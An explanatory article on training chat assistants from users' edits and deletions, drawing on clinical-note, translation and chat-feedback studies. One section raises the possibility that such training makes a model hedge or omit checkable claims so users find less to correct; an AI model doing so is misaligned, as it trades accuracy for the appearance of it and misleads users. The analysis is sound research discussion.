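# Training Chat Assistants on Users' Edits and Deletions of Their Replies

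## How an edited reply becomes training data

Developers can improve an AI assistant by training it on the changes people make to its drafts. Someone asks the assistant for an email, a summary or a piece of code, then cuts parts of the result, rewrites others and keeps the rest. If the software stores both versions, the developer has a record of what the assistant wrote and what the person was prepared to use. These records are cheap because people edit drafts for their own purposes, without being paid.

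Deletions are also ambiguous. A user who replaces a wrong date shows the developer which date they believe is right, while a user who deletes it shows only that they did not want it there. A developer can train on either kind of change, and the two may have quite different effects on how often the assistant states checkable facts.

### Next-word probabilities and how training shifts them

A chat assistant runs on a language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model attaches a probability to every word that could come next. In their illustration the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one word at random according to those numbers, adds it to the text and runs the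 model again. Once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole reply is the same kind of product, carried on to the last word. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

Models get these probabilities from pretraining, in which they predict the next word across a very large body of text. This teaches them grammar and many facts. But a sentence that begins "The bridge opened in" needs a year, and the model will usually produce one even if its training text didn't establish the right year.

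Developers then adjust the probabilities further. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply target texts and train the model to be more likely to produce them. Instruction tuning uses this method on hundreds of thousands of example questions and answers to turn a raw text predictor into a model that answers questions.

A reward is a numerical score for a whole reply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to write an ideal reply, but the result depends on whether the reward measures the right thing.

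Preference tuning starts from comparisons, usually made by a paid annotator who reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the chosen one and less likely to write replies like the other.

### The edit triple, and a bridge

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describe a setup that later work adopted. An edit triple consists of a context *x*, the assistant's reply *y*, and the user's final version *y′*. The context is the user's request plus anything else the assistant can see, such as the open document or a calendar. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, call it an "empty edit" when the user changes nothing and *y′* equals *y*. They treat the user's edits as random, so the same request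 and draft can lead to different final versions, each with its own probability.

Both papers also give each triple an edit cost, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns *y* into *y′*. They count these edits in tokens, though words are easier to follow.

Suppose three people ask for a short paragraph about a local bridge and all get the same reply, which includes the sentence "It opened in 1987." Ana deletes the sentence, Ben changes the year to 1989, and Chloe leaves the paragraph unchanged.

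| User | What the final version has | Edit cost in words | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No opening date | 4 (four deletions) | Deletion signal |
| Ben | "It opened in 1989." | 1 (one substitution) | Correction signal |
| Chloe | "It opened in 1987." | 0 | Empty edit |

A deletion signal is a record that the user removed words, or marked them as unwanted, without supplying a replacement. A correction signal is a record that the user replaced or added words, which shows what the user wanted. Real edits are often messier, and one triple can contain both signals. For example, a user might cut one sentence and fix a name in the next.

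Misra and colleagues take a higher edit cost to mean a more deficient reply, yet the same reply here has a cost of 4 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0 for Chloe. Their theory deals with this by averaging over users. If people like Ana, Ben and Chloe were equally common, the reply's expected cost would be 5/3, or about 1.7 words. Only Ben's edit changes the answer to when the bridge opened, but its cost is a quarter of Ana's because edit cost measures how much text changed, and correcting a year changes only one word.

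None of the three records includes the user's reason. Ana may have known that the date was wrong, or she may just have wanted a shorter paragraph. Chloe may have looked the date up, or never have noticed it. Gao and colleagues concede that edits arise naturally but do not express the preference behind them. The records also don't establish when the bridge opened, because Ben could be mistaken. Misra and colleagues argue that edits should be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in their own task. That seems right, but the stake is only in having a usable paragraph, and a paragraph can be usable with no date, or with a wrong one that nobody will check.

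Misra and colleagues point out that one set of triples can feed all the kinds of training described above:

- Supervised fine-tuning takes the final version as its target. Ana's triple then raises the probability of a paragraph with no date, Ben's raises the probability of "1989", and Chloe's raises the probability of "1987".
- Preference tuning treats the final version as better than the draft. Ana's triple ranks the undated paragraph above the dated one, and Ben's ranks 1989 above 1987. Chloe's triple drops out, since her two versions are identical.
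- Reinforcement learning can use the edit cost as a penalty. The draft scores −4, −1 and 0, with no indication of which words were at fault.

Both teams tested the framework on style, not on facts like the bridge's date, so whether it extends to factual claims is an open question. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, play the user and edit according to hidden preferences, such as bullet points for notes on an encyclopedia article or an informal tone for an email to a friend. Their own method infers a description of the user's taste from past edits and adds it to later prompts, without retraining the model. Misra and colleagues did fine-tune models, but on tasks adapted from the same two environments.

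### Four ways to handle a date

A checkable claim is a statement specific enough that evidence could show it to be true or false. "It opened in 1987" is one, while "The bridge is a much-loved landmark" hardly qualifies. After training on edits, the model might still give a date, which might be right, the next time somebody asks about the bridge. It might also do one of the following.

It might hedge, which means making a claim vaguer or less certain. "It opened in the late 1980s" is vaguer. It can still be checked, but it is true whether the year was 1987 or 1989, so both Ben and Chloe could leave it unchanged. "It may have opened in 1987" is less certain, and almost no evidence could show it to be false.

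It might leave the date out, which is an omission. Readers will seldom notice one, because a paragraph with no opening date looks finished.

Or it might state that it does not know when the bridge opened. This is an abstention, a term that also covers declining to answer at all. Neither an abstention nor an omission gives the reader the date, but an abstention tells them that there is something to look up.

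None of these is a fault in itself. If the evidence is split between 1987 and 1989, "the late 1980s" is the best thing to write. The phrase becomes a loss when the model could have given the right year but training has made the vaguer wording more probable.

### Where people edit replies directly

Edit triples come from products that let people edit the assistant's text directly. *Pattern 9B*, Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI products, recommends letting users edit every part of the output as if they had written it themselves.

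Document editors and email programs are the most familiar case. In Google Docs, the "Help me write" feature produces a first draft, which the user reviews, refines and inserts into the document. Gmail has the same feature. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* describes editable areas inside the conversation for emails, posts, documents and code. The user can type directly in the draft. ChatGPT saves the changes with the conversation after a short delay and can use the edited version to answer follow-up questions.

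Hospitals and clinics produce more consequential triples. "Ambient" documentation systems record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician revises before it enters the patient's record. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a pilot of one such system, Abridge, at the University of California, Irvine. The record system's audit trails had kept both the draft and the final text, which gave the researchers 71,173 pairs of note sections from 241 clinicians. They analysed the edits and did not train a model on them, but the data have the form that training needs. The data also include many empty edits, and four of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify accepted the drafts almost unchanged.

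In code editors, the assistant proposes code and the programmer accepts it, changes it or discards it. Since 24 April 2026 GitHub has reserved the right to train the models behind Copilot, its coding assistant, on "Outputs accepted or modified by you". The policy covers individual users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, and exempts business and enterprise customers. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' ChatGPT content unless they opt out, but the page does not mention edits to drafts.

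Role-play apps are a smaller case, but their controls are unusually clear. In AI Dungeon, where a player and a model take turns writing a story, the player can click on a block of the model's text, change it, and have the model continue from the changed version. A Retry button asks for a different version of the latest passage, and an Erase button removes the last turn, whoever wrote it. Erasing one of the model's turns is the least precise kind of deletion signal, since it covers every word of the passage.

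All of these products miss some edits. If a user copies a draft out of ChatGPT and fixes it in another program, the developer sees only the original draft and can hardly tell this user from one who liked every word.

### Actions that look similar

Many chat products let people edit their own earlier messages, which is easily confused with editing the model's replies. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) announced a feature that lets users revise a message they have already sent, get a new response and switch between the versions. In the notation above, the user has changed *x*. The model wrote both replies, so there is no human-edited *y′*. If Ana rewrites her request to ask for "a paragraph about the bridge's design", the new reply may well omit the date, but she has not deleted the date from a reply herself.

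Pressing thumbs-down grades the reply as a whole. If Ben did that instead of fixing the year, the developer would learn that he disliked the paragraph but would have to guess which sentence he objected to. Products generally collect ratings separately from edits. GitHub's policy lists thumbs ratings separately, and Gmail puts "Good suggestion" and "Bad suggestion" buttons below the generated text. The privacy terms can also differ. Rating a ChatGPT reply may send the entire conversation to training even if the user has opted out, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole related conversation when a user presses either thumb.

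Deleting a conversation is different again, because it concerns storage. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that when a user deletes a saved chat, it disappears from the account immediately and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats already stripped of identifying details. The deletion doesn't show which words were unwanted, since the user may have liked every reply, and it normally destroys the record of the chat.

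People also correct assistants by writing back. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer and, after not getting one, replies "I said YES or NO only." Such messages can include the reason for a correction, which an edit lacks, but they do not include the corrected text, so the training method has to infer it. Results so far are mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that training on the content of follow-up messages helped on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex questions.

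### More accurate, or harder to fault

If users edit less after a developer trains on many thousands of triples like Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's, the assistant may be getting its dates right. Or it may be giving fewer and vaguer dates, so that users find less to change. The same difficulty affects the figures that companies watch. GitHub reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages after it began training on data from Microsoft employees. Acceptance is a good sign that programmers found the suggestions useful, but weaker evidence that the code was correct.

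The main question about this kind of training is whether it makes a model more accurate or only harder to fault. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by training a general chat assistant on real users' deletions and then counting the hedges and checkable claims in its replies. The evidence has to come from related work on clinical summaries, translation, coding assistants, training for factual accuracy and preference tuning. An editor can check a translation or a clinical summary against its source, but a chat assistant asked about a bridge may be answering from its training alone, and the person reading the answer often has nothing to compare it with.

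## What users change, delete and miss

Ana may have deleted the bridge's opening date because it was wrong, because she had a word limit, because it was irrelevant to a piece about the bridge's design, or because her readers live beside the bridge and already know it. People cut other things because they are private, such as a mention of an operation in an email to a manager, or because the tone is wrong.

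Only one of these reasons concerns accuracy, and the best evidence on how often it applies comes from hospitals, where record systems keep both the draft and the final note.

### Why clinicians edit

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge to draft their notes. The researchers showed them examples of edits and asked about the reasons for such changes. Seventeen mentioned keeping the record accurate, 25 mentioned details that their specialty needs, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary standards, and 26 wanted a note that looked professional and was quick to read. Accuracy came up least often, but these are counts of clinicians, and one who mentioned all four reasons may still spend most of their editing time fixing errors.

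Some errors were serious. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Other edits changed statements that weren't false. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. An oncology clinician described having to list every detail of a consent discussion because billing required it. A model trained on these edits would learn the hospital's legal and billing practices as well as its medical ones.

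### How many edits concern facts

The same group counted edits in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026). They took 200 notes by 73 clinicians, drafted by two commercial systems, and compared each draft with its final version word by word. The comparison found 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. Eight coders then labelled 713 edited passages by subject. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 4.1% involved a change in how certain the note sounded. (A passage could have several labels, so the figures add up to more than 100%.)

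The labels record only what each edit was about, not whether it corrected an error. For example, changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" counts as a symptom edit, though the draft's version may have been true. The researchers had no recordings of the visits and did not check whether the draft or the edit was right. The coders also agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study therefore shows that most edits involved medical content, but not what share corrected a false statement. The other studies of clinical edits described below don't report that share either.

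An edit can also be correct even when the model made no mistake. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), by a team with ties to Abridge, studied notes from 30,000 patient encounters in the United States. The team sorted changes in medical content into five kinds: correcting a factual error, filling an omission, condensing, adjusting how specific the note is, and adjusting how confident it sounds. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. For example, a clinician might add a laboratory result that the model never received, or something seen during the examination that nobody said aloud.

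Training on such an addition teaches the model to write a result it cannot see. Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits because real edits are not publicly available. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, revised AI-drafted hospital summaries until their content matched what clinicians had written for the same patients. Three small models trained on the revised summaries then covered more of what a clinician would include, but more of their statements lacked support in the patient's records. The accuracy score of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. The simulated edits mostly made the summaries longer, so the experiment is better evidence about additions than deletions.

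Professional writers edit quite differently. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), researchers paid 18 writers with creative-writing training to improve 1,057 paragraphs by three leading models of the time. About three quarters of the paragraphs were fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits, of which 74% were replacements, 18% deletions and 8% insertions, and gave each edit a category. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%. None of the seven categories was for factual errors, and the writers chose "Other" only ten times, so almost no edits concerned facts. However, short stories have few facts to get wrong, and the writers weren't asked to check facts.

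### The same flaw, deleted or rewritten

Three of those writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, averaging 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. All three disliked a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and rewrote it, while the third called it redundant and deleted it. A developer would have received two correction signals and one deletion signal about the same phrase.

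The counts also depend on how software compares the two versions. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 note sections sentence by sentence, also at Irvine. They counted 216,199 dropped sentences, 165,939 inserted ones and 52,542 replaced ones. That is about four dropped sentences for each replaced one, whereas replacements outnumbered deletions by more than two to one in the word-by-word comparison of 200 notes.

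Much of the gap probably comes from the method. Zhou and colleagues' program paired a draft sentence with a final sentence only if the two were similar enough. Otherwise it recorded one as dropped and the other as inserted. Suppose Ben had corrected the date by changing "It opened in 1987" to "Traffic has crossed it since 1989". Such a program could easily record a deletion and an addition instead of a correction. A developer who wants to treat deletions and corrections differently has to decide how much rewriting still counts as a correction.

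Many real deletions seem meant to shorten the text. In the Irvine data, Cho and colleagues found that editing cut the number of clinical terms by 29.1% and everyday health terms by 28.1%. If clinicians had mainly been replacing lay language with medical language, the number of clinical terms would have fallen less. The median note had 23 fewer uses of clinical terms after editing but only nine fewer distinct terms, which suggests that a good part of the cutting removed repetition.

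### Who adds hedges and who removes them

Clinicians often make a draft sound less certain. In the passages they rewrote, Zhou and colleagues counted 6,990 hedging terms before editing and 10,381 after. The most common swap, made 71 times, was from "likely" to "possibly". The reverse swap was not among the ten most common.

The overall increase in hedging terms mostly reflects the greater length of the rewritten passages. They averaged 5.45 words per note section, against 3.8 in the drafts, so the rate rose only from about 2.9 hedging terms per hundred words to about 3.0. The researchers' list of hedging terms also included words as common as "or" and "if". Their separate count of direction is somewhat better evidence, with 3,440 sections becoming less certain and 2,516 becoming more certain. This fits the interviews, in which one clinician complained that "I say 'possibly this'" and the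 draft presents it as definite. In such a case, the added hedge corrects the draft by restoring what the clinician said.

At least one of the professional writers wanted the opposite, objecting to the models' habit of putting "seem to" before a verb. The writer argued that "amplified" is better than "seemed to amplify" unless there is real doubt. If a developer pooled the edits of doctors and novelists, the two groups could push the model in opposite directions on hedging words.

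### Drafts that nobody changed

An empty edit may come from a user who approved the draft, skimmed it or never used it.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month trial with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis. The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and 143 notes (14.9%) had none changed. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so the same draft could be edited very little or very heavily depending on who received it.

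The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information from the visit that was wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The study did not match the ratings to the editing figures, so it can't show how many of the untouched notes contained errors. But about a third of the rated drafts had an error and about a seventh of the notes were not edited, so at least some of the untouched notes probably contained errors. Deletions can't reveal omissions, the most common error, because a user can fix an omission only by adding something.

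Experts can miss errors even when they are looking for them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Rating a scan differs from checking a paragraph, but these radiologists had the image in front of them and the training to judge it, while Chloe may have had nothing to check the date against.

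*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In real-world trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The drafts were generally longer than what clinicians write themselves. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the draft reply to a patient with knee and elbow pain was 103 words long, and the physician sent 59 words. If a physician ignores a draft and writes a reply from scratch, the software might misleadingly log the draft as untouched or completely deleted.

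### How much a deletion reveals

A made-up example shows how these problems combine. Suppose an assistant's drafts contain 100 checkable claims, 20 of them false. Users delete 10 of the false claims because they notice the errors, and 8 of the 80 true ones for length, tone or the other reasons above.

| Invented example | False claims | True claims | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
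| Kept | 10 | 72 | 82 | 12% |
| All claims | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

A deleted claim has a 56% chance of being false (10/18), compared with 12% for a kept claim (10/82) and 20% for a claim picked at random. Deletions are therefore clearly informative. But a developer who treated every deleted claim as false would be wrong 8 times in 18, and one who treated every kept claim as true would accept half of all the false claims.

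Editing raised the share of the drafts' claims that are true from 80% to 88%, but reduced the number of true claims from 80 to 72. A model that learned to imitate the edited drafts could also become more accurate while making fewer true claims.

How strongly a deletion suggests that a claim is false depends on how often users delete false claims and how often they delete true ones. Users here delete half of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones, so they are five times as likely to delete a false claim. Before any edits, 20% of claims are false, which gives odds of 1 to 4. A deletion multiplies those odds by five, to 5 to 4, so a deleted claim has a 56% chance of being false.

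Now suppose the assistant improves until only 5% of its claims are false, while users behave as before. Of 200 claims, 10 are false, and users delete 5 of them. They also delete 19 of the 190 true ones. Only 5 of the 24 deleted claims, or 21%, are false. As a model becomes more accurate, a larger share of the claims its users delete are true, even if the users are just as careful.

Deletion can even be weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose hurried users cut 16 of the original 80 true claims to save space, but notice and cut only 3 of the 20 false ones. A deleted claim is then false with probability 3/19, or 16%, compared with 20% for claims in general. Finding out which case applies would require checking every claim in a large set of drafts, including the claims users kept, and the studies of editing above did not do that.

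### When users complain instead

Many people who are unhappy with a chat assistant's reply write back instead of editing it. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic labelled the conversations with an automated tool and gave the Stanford researchers grouped results, so the researchers never read the conversations. They had checked the labelling instructions on samples of only ten conversations each from another dataset, so the percentages are rough.

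The tool found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in 49.7% of conversations. In about half of those, the user tried to repair the problem directly, by correcting the assistant or supplying missing material. In another 22.3%, the user mostly restated the request. Direct repair was productive 61.8% of the time, and correcting a factual error was productive 76.8% of the time. An outcome counted as productive if the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning, even if the final answer was wrong.

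Invented information was the source of friction in 8.3% of the conversations that had friction, or about 4% of all conversations. Inventions that users accept without question cause no friction, so this figure doesn't measure how often the assistant makes things up. Shao and colleagues also estimated that people mainly used replies unmodified 21% of the time for the lowest-stakes tasks and 13% for the highest. They note that the true figures are probably lower, since users may edit the text after leaving the conversation.

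A complaint can give a reason, which an edit does not, but it is still hard to train on. Liu and colleagues looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, marking praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, stating that the reply was wrong, explaining how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. More than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

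Praise was a poor guide to whether a reply was good, because many of the LMSYS users who gave it were encouraging the model to do something harmful that it should have refused. Feedback was also hard to detect automatically. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

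For the training experiment, Liu and colleagues collected requests whose first reply had drawn a complaint, then used GPT-4o-mini to write two versions of new replies, one after seeing the complaint and the other after seeing only the original request. They fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new replies at a time. Two models and two collections gave four comparisons.

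Using the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, in three of the four cases. Vicuna, for instance, rose from 6.38 to 6.86 with the WildChat data. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaint lowered scores in all four cases. Vicuna fell from 27.97 to 23.38, below the 26.0 it had scored before any of this training, and Mistral fell from 51.66 to 31.80.

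One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the actual instructions less closely. If that is right, training on edits carries a similar risk. Ana's word limit was specific to her task, but a model trained on her deletion might apply it to someone who asked for a full history of the bridge.

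### Which edits reach training

Developers can train only on the edits and deletions they are allowed to use. GitHub exempts its business customers, so code that a professional team edits under a business licence, perhaps with a colleague reviewing it, stays out of Copilot's training data. The remaining edits come from individuals who have not opted out, and who may check more or less carefully than other users.

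IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) that opting out of ChatGPT training keeps new chats out of training but does not withdraw earlier ones that were already eligible. OpenAI's contractors were reading real conversations.

Deleting a chat goes further, except when OpenAI has already removed the identifying details from it. Deletion also doesn't change a model that has already trained on the text.

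This matters most for people who delete something because it is private. If a user cuts a medical detail from an email and the developer keeps the edit triple, the draft still contains the detail, and anyone who compares the two versions can see that the user removed it.

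## What a deletion says and what a correction says

Ana's deletion doesn't include a replacement, as Ben's correction does, and it also shows less precisely which part was wrong. She may have objected only to the year, but deleting just the year would have left "It opened in", which isn't a sentence.

A missing replacement matters more when the deleted claim has many alternatives. If a user strikes out a draft's statement that the bridge charges a toll because it is wrong, the developer can infer that crossing is free. If the user strikes out 1987 as the year the bridge opened, dozens of plausible years remain.

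| | Deletion signal | Correction signal |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault is | Somewhere in the deleted words | Usually in the replaced words, though people also rewrite text that was fine |
| What the user wanted instead | Unknown, and possibly nothing | The user's own wording, which may be one of several that would do |
| Content missing from the draft | Never visible | Visible if the user adds it |
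| Effort for the user | Select and delete | Think of a replacement, perhaps look it up, and type it |

### Missing content

Users can report an omission only by adding the missing text, which takes more work than deleting and requires knowing the missing fact. A developer who collected only deletions would therefore get plenty of evidence of unwanted text but none of omissions.

Translation researchers met this problem when they asked people to mark errors. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which annotators highlight the faulty words in a machine translation and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. An omission leaves nothing to highlight, so the researchers added a dummy word, "MISSING", after each translation for annotators to mark instead. The number of omissions correlated with the overall score almost as strongly (−0.45) as the number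 of major errors did (−0.52), and much more strongly than the number of minor errors (−0.20).

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), Google's entry in an error-detection contest, marks an omission on the source words that the translation leaves out. This works for translations and could work for clinical summaries, but a chat reply about a bridge, for example, usually has no source text to mark.

### Ten people mark and correct

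The most direct comparison of the two signals comes from machine translation and predates today's chat assistants. For *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting. They worked on sentences from English TED talks that a neural system had translated into German. Each person marked the errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for each of a further 100. They marked errors by clicking on the wrong words and corrected them by deleting, inserting or replacing words. They could see the English sentence but were told not to use a dictionary.

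Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and about 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character (0.6 compared with 0.03). The paper's conclusion describes the saving from marking as "several orders of magnitude", which is more than either figure supports.

When the participants had a choice, they marked 61.9% of the sentences, though six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting. The rule they described most often was to correct sentences that needed extra words or a different word order, and to mark sentences that only had wrong words, because then they didn't have to find the right ones. Users of a chat assistant may behave similarly. Deleting a doubtful year is quicker than looking up the right one, so deletions may be especially common for facts that are tedious to check.

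The participants agreed with one another less when marking than when correcting. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), they scored 0.201 for marking and 0.542 for correcting. They were also less consistent with themselves when they saw the same sentences again, averaging 0.522 for marking and 0.820 for correcting. These scores are based on only 15 repeated sentences, and they compare how much of each sentence people marked or changed, so two people who marked different words could still get a perfect score.

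Later studies compared the marked words themselves and found still modest agreement. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared pairs of human annotators across 14 language pairs. On a scale where 100% means identical marks, agreement averaged 47%, ranging from 12% for English-to-Japanese to 93% for English-to-Maasai, where the translations were often so bad that annotators marked the entire passage.

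### Needless edits and missed errors

In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, people marking errors left 26.2% of the sentences untouched, while people correcting them left only 0.29%, or three sentences out of more than a thousand. The two sets of drafts were of similar quality, so either the markers missed errors or the correctors changed sentences that had none.

The markers seem to have missed some errors, and the correctors seem to have made some unnecessary changes. The markers had no way to point out a missing word, so a sentence with no other fault would have gone unmarked. One draft, for example, dropped the word "ordinarily" from a sentence about fish and wildlife. The researchers also found that correctors had changed translations that were already accurate and fluent. For "It was a thick forest", the draft used a German word for "thick" that doesn't suit forests. The corrector fixed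 it, but also replaced the plain German for "it was" with a wordier phrase that means the same. A model trained on the corrected sentence can't distinguish the necessary change from the unnecessary one.

Over-editing is probably worse when correcting is the job. Paid correctors may feel they haven't done any work if they submit a sentence unchanged, whereas someone who just needs a usable email has no reason to change a good sentence. The physicians in the Davis trial, for instance, left many notes entirely unchanged.

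The correctors also missed errors. In one talk, the speaker mentioned software called "cadnano", which appeared in the draft as "Caboano". The correctors left the wrong name in, although the English sentence on the screen had the right one. In another sentence, the speaker studies the chemistry of today's ocean, but in the draft the speaker is looking at the ocean's chemistry today. The corrector rewrote much of that sentence and kept the misreading. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect. Editors fix the more obvious problems and miss mistakes that don't make the sentence sound odd.

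Corrections have a serious weakness as training data for factual accuracy. A wrong name or date rarely sounds odd, so a user may polish the sentence around it without noticing the error. The final version then contains a false claim in better prose, and a developer who treats that version as the target will train the model to repeat the claim.

### What the translation system learned

Kreutzer and colleagues then continued training the translation system on about 1,040 sentences with each kind of feedback. With corrections, the system learned to produce the corrected sentence. With marks, training raised the probability of the unmarked words and lowered that of the marked ones.

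They scored the results against human translations of the same talks. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases the two share, and METEOR also counts some near-matches. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All marks | 24.6 | 44.2 |
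| Marks placed at random | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Corrections, reduced to one score per sentence | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Marks, reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 | 43.8 |

Marks and corrections raised BLEU by the same amount. Since a correction takes about five times as long, it is fairer to compare all of the marks with a fifth of the corrections. Marks then score higher on BLEU, 24.6 to 24.1, but both score 44.2 on METEOR, which makes the advantage of marking for a fixed amount of human time less certain. When the researchers varied the amount of data, marking became the better use of time only after about five and a half hours of annotation.

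For the last two rows, the researchers kept only one number from the feedback on each sentence, the share of its words that somebody had marked or changed. The system then trained on its own drafts, with every word in a sentence weighted by that number. For corrections, this worked exactly as well as training on the corrected text, so the replacement words, the main thing a correction has and a mark lacks, added nothing measurable. Even random marks produced about half of the METEOR gain. Much of the improvement may have come from extra training on TED talks and from having a rough measure of each draft's quality.

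Replacements may still be useful. The gains were small, and differences between methods are hard to detect within 0.7 BLEU points. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two recent translation systems must differ by about 3 BLEU points for there to be an 80% chance that human judges will clearly agree with the ranking. Kreutzer and colleagues also suspected that over-editing had made the corrected sentences less like the human translations, which would have unfairly lowered the scores for corrections.

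Three bilingual raters also compared 120 translations from each retrained system with the original system's versions. Of the translations that differed from the original's, they judged 43.0% better and 36.4% worse after training on marks, and 49.1% better and 34.7% worse after training on corrections. Corrections did a little better, but with so few sentences the difference could be chance.

### How far a mark resembles a deletion

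Marks and deletions both pick out unwanted words without supplying new ones. But a mark usually means that something else belongs in that place, so it is closer to a correction without the replacement than to a deletion. A user who deletes a sentence may want nothing there at all. Annotators in a later study by the same group had instructions to mark the words they would "edit or delete", so their marks would cover both Ben's objection and Ana's.

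Deletions also tend to cover more text than an annotator's marks, because the user needs a finished document. One of the TED talks contained the sentence "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population", and the draft had "he died" instead of "he killed". An annotator could mark only the wrong verb. If a user deleted only the verb, the sentence would be broken, but deleting the whole sentence would also remove the correct figure of 63 percent. Training on many deletions like that would teach a model to avoid true claims that appear next to false ones.

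The unmarked words differ too. Annotators read every sentence for errors, so treating what they leave alone as correct is fairly reasonable. But when Kocmi and colleagues planted strings of random words in some translations as an attention check, annotators marked the nonsense only 56% of the time. They gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, so they usually noticed that something was wrong but often didn't mark it. Users writing an email may not even have read the words they kept.

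For all these reasons, the finding that marks are nearly as useful as corrections is probably too optimistic about deletions.

### Crossing words out to get a rewrite

A deletion can also be a request for new wording. *QuickEdit* (Grangier and Auli, 2017) describes a translation tool in which the user crosses out unwanted words in a draft and the model rewrites the sentence without them. The model reads the source sentence and the draft, with each crossed-out word flagged. The marks guide that rewrite but do not change the model.

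In one example, the draft had an actor speaking about "the separation of his wife", and the rewrite changed this to a separation "from his wife". In another, the model avoided the crossed-out word but didn't find the right one, changing investors "being obscured by" the US government's inability to pay its debts to investors "being insane by" its insolvency.

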